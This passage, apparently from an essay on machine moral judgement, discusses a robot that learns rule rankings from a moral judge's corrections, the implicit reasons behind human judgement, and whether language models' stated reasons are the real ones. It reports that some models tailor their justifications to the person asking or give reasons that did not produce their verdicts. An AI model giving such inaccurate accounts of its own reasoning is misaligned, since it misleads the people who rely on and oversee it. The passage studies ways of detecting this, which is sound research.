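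Then someone starts drowning while another person is standing on the bridge, between the robot and the water. The robot can't follow both rules and has no ranking for them, so it picks one at random and waits. A "moral judge", who could be a human observer, tells it that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The robot already has this rule, so it ranks it above the one it acted on. If the rule were missing, the robot would add it. The next time this happens, a filter removes every move that doesn't help with the rescue, and the robot chooses from the rest.

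This improves on a bare label because the robot can use the judge's reason to identify which rule to strengthen, just as "killing is no worse than letting die" would show which weight to change for case C. People also naturally criticise one another this way.

However, the ranking applies to every later case. Suppose three people are now on the bridge, the robot pushes them all into the water to reach one swimmer, and the judge says it should have waited because there were people on the bridge. The robot would then rank waiting above rescuing while still ranking rescuing above waiting. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work, but this judge is consistent. The number of people matters, and the robot has no feature for it. If it had a feature for "several people on the bridge", the judge could cite that, and the rankings would no longer contradict each other.

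The proposal also assumes that the robot is given the morally relevant facts and a list of the moves that carry out each duty. The robot accepts every correction and can't ask the judge to justify one, so a bad judge could teach it anything. Baum and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the system and plan to begin with a judge that follows handwritten rules.

### People can't always explain themselves either

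If moral judgement requires stating reasons, many people don't meet the requirement either. A nurse may see at once that a joke has humiliated a patient but struggle to say what was wrong with it. After her stroke, Churchland's Aunt Betty couldn't have stated a reason for anything she did, but it would be absurd to say she had stopped making moral judgements.

Guarini distinguishes two "spaces of reasons". In the implicit one, many considerations affect a quick verdict without the person being aware of them. For example, people who oppose abortion after rape are often surprised by how strongly Thomson's violinist thought experiment affects them, which suggests that they don't fully know what their verdicts depend on. In the explicit space, people state considerations and argue about them. Guarini intends his network as a crude model of the implicit space only.

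Classifiers may therefore resemble an important part of moral thought. But the nurse can do things that a classifier can't. If a colleague tells her that the patient made the joke himself, she can see that this matters, even if it had never occurred to her before. She can also remember laughing at a similar joke last week and wonder whether she was wrong to. She doesn't need to reason every time she judges, as long as she can when someone challenges her. Guarini suggests that a network's hidden layer could feed a separate process that reasons about cases, but he hasn't built one.

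Whether a program needs to give reasons also depends on how its verdicts are used. One that flags rude messages for a moderator can do its job without them, but a patient who is refused a kidney deserves an explanation that she can check and dispute.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Language models can give reasons for a verdict, reply to objections and change their answers, but it is less clear what has changed when they do. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Benchmarking agents*, ask whether the agent we are testing is the whole model, the model within one conversation, or a larger system that lets the model act. The answer affects whether a model can revise a judgement. A model may concede a point in one conversation and give its old verdict in the next, because conceding didn't change its weights.

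A correct verdict can also rest on a bad reason, as when COMETH correctly predicted people's verdict on the farmer after inventing an armed attacker. A test that scores only verdicts would count this as a success, so researchers need to score the reasons as well.

Even a high score for reasons could be misleading. The classifier that judged 100 cuttings by whether they happened in a hospital got 96 right. Suppose we add a program that prints "because the patient consented" after every "permissible" and "because the patient did not consent" after every "wrong". In those 96 cases, the printed reason would be true and morally relevant, and an ethicist would probably approve of it. But the classifier has no information about consent, so consent can't have produced any of its verdicts.

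Counterfactual pairs would expose the problem, because removing the patient's consent would leave the verdict unchanged. But an unchanged verdict doesn't always mean the removed fact played no part, since a verdict can have more than one sufficient reason. If Jack kills Jill for money and revenge, the killing would still be wrong without the money, but greed may have been a real reason for condemning it. Measuring the change in the score as well as the verdict would often reveal this.

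Some language models, such as those in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, tailor their justifications to the person asking, which gives some grounds for suspicion. If the justification changes while the verdict stays the same, at least one of the justifications probably didn't produce the verdict.

The models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested often changed their verdicts when asked to explain themselves first. Moving the same instructions within the prompt changed almost as many verdicts, even though it gave the models no new reasons, so the changes alone don't show that the models were reasoning their way to better answers. Researchers could test whether the explanations made a difference by editing one step of an explanation, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether the verdict changes to match.
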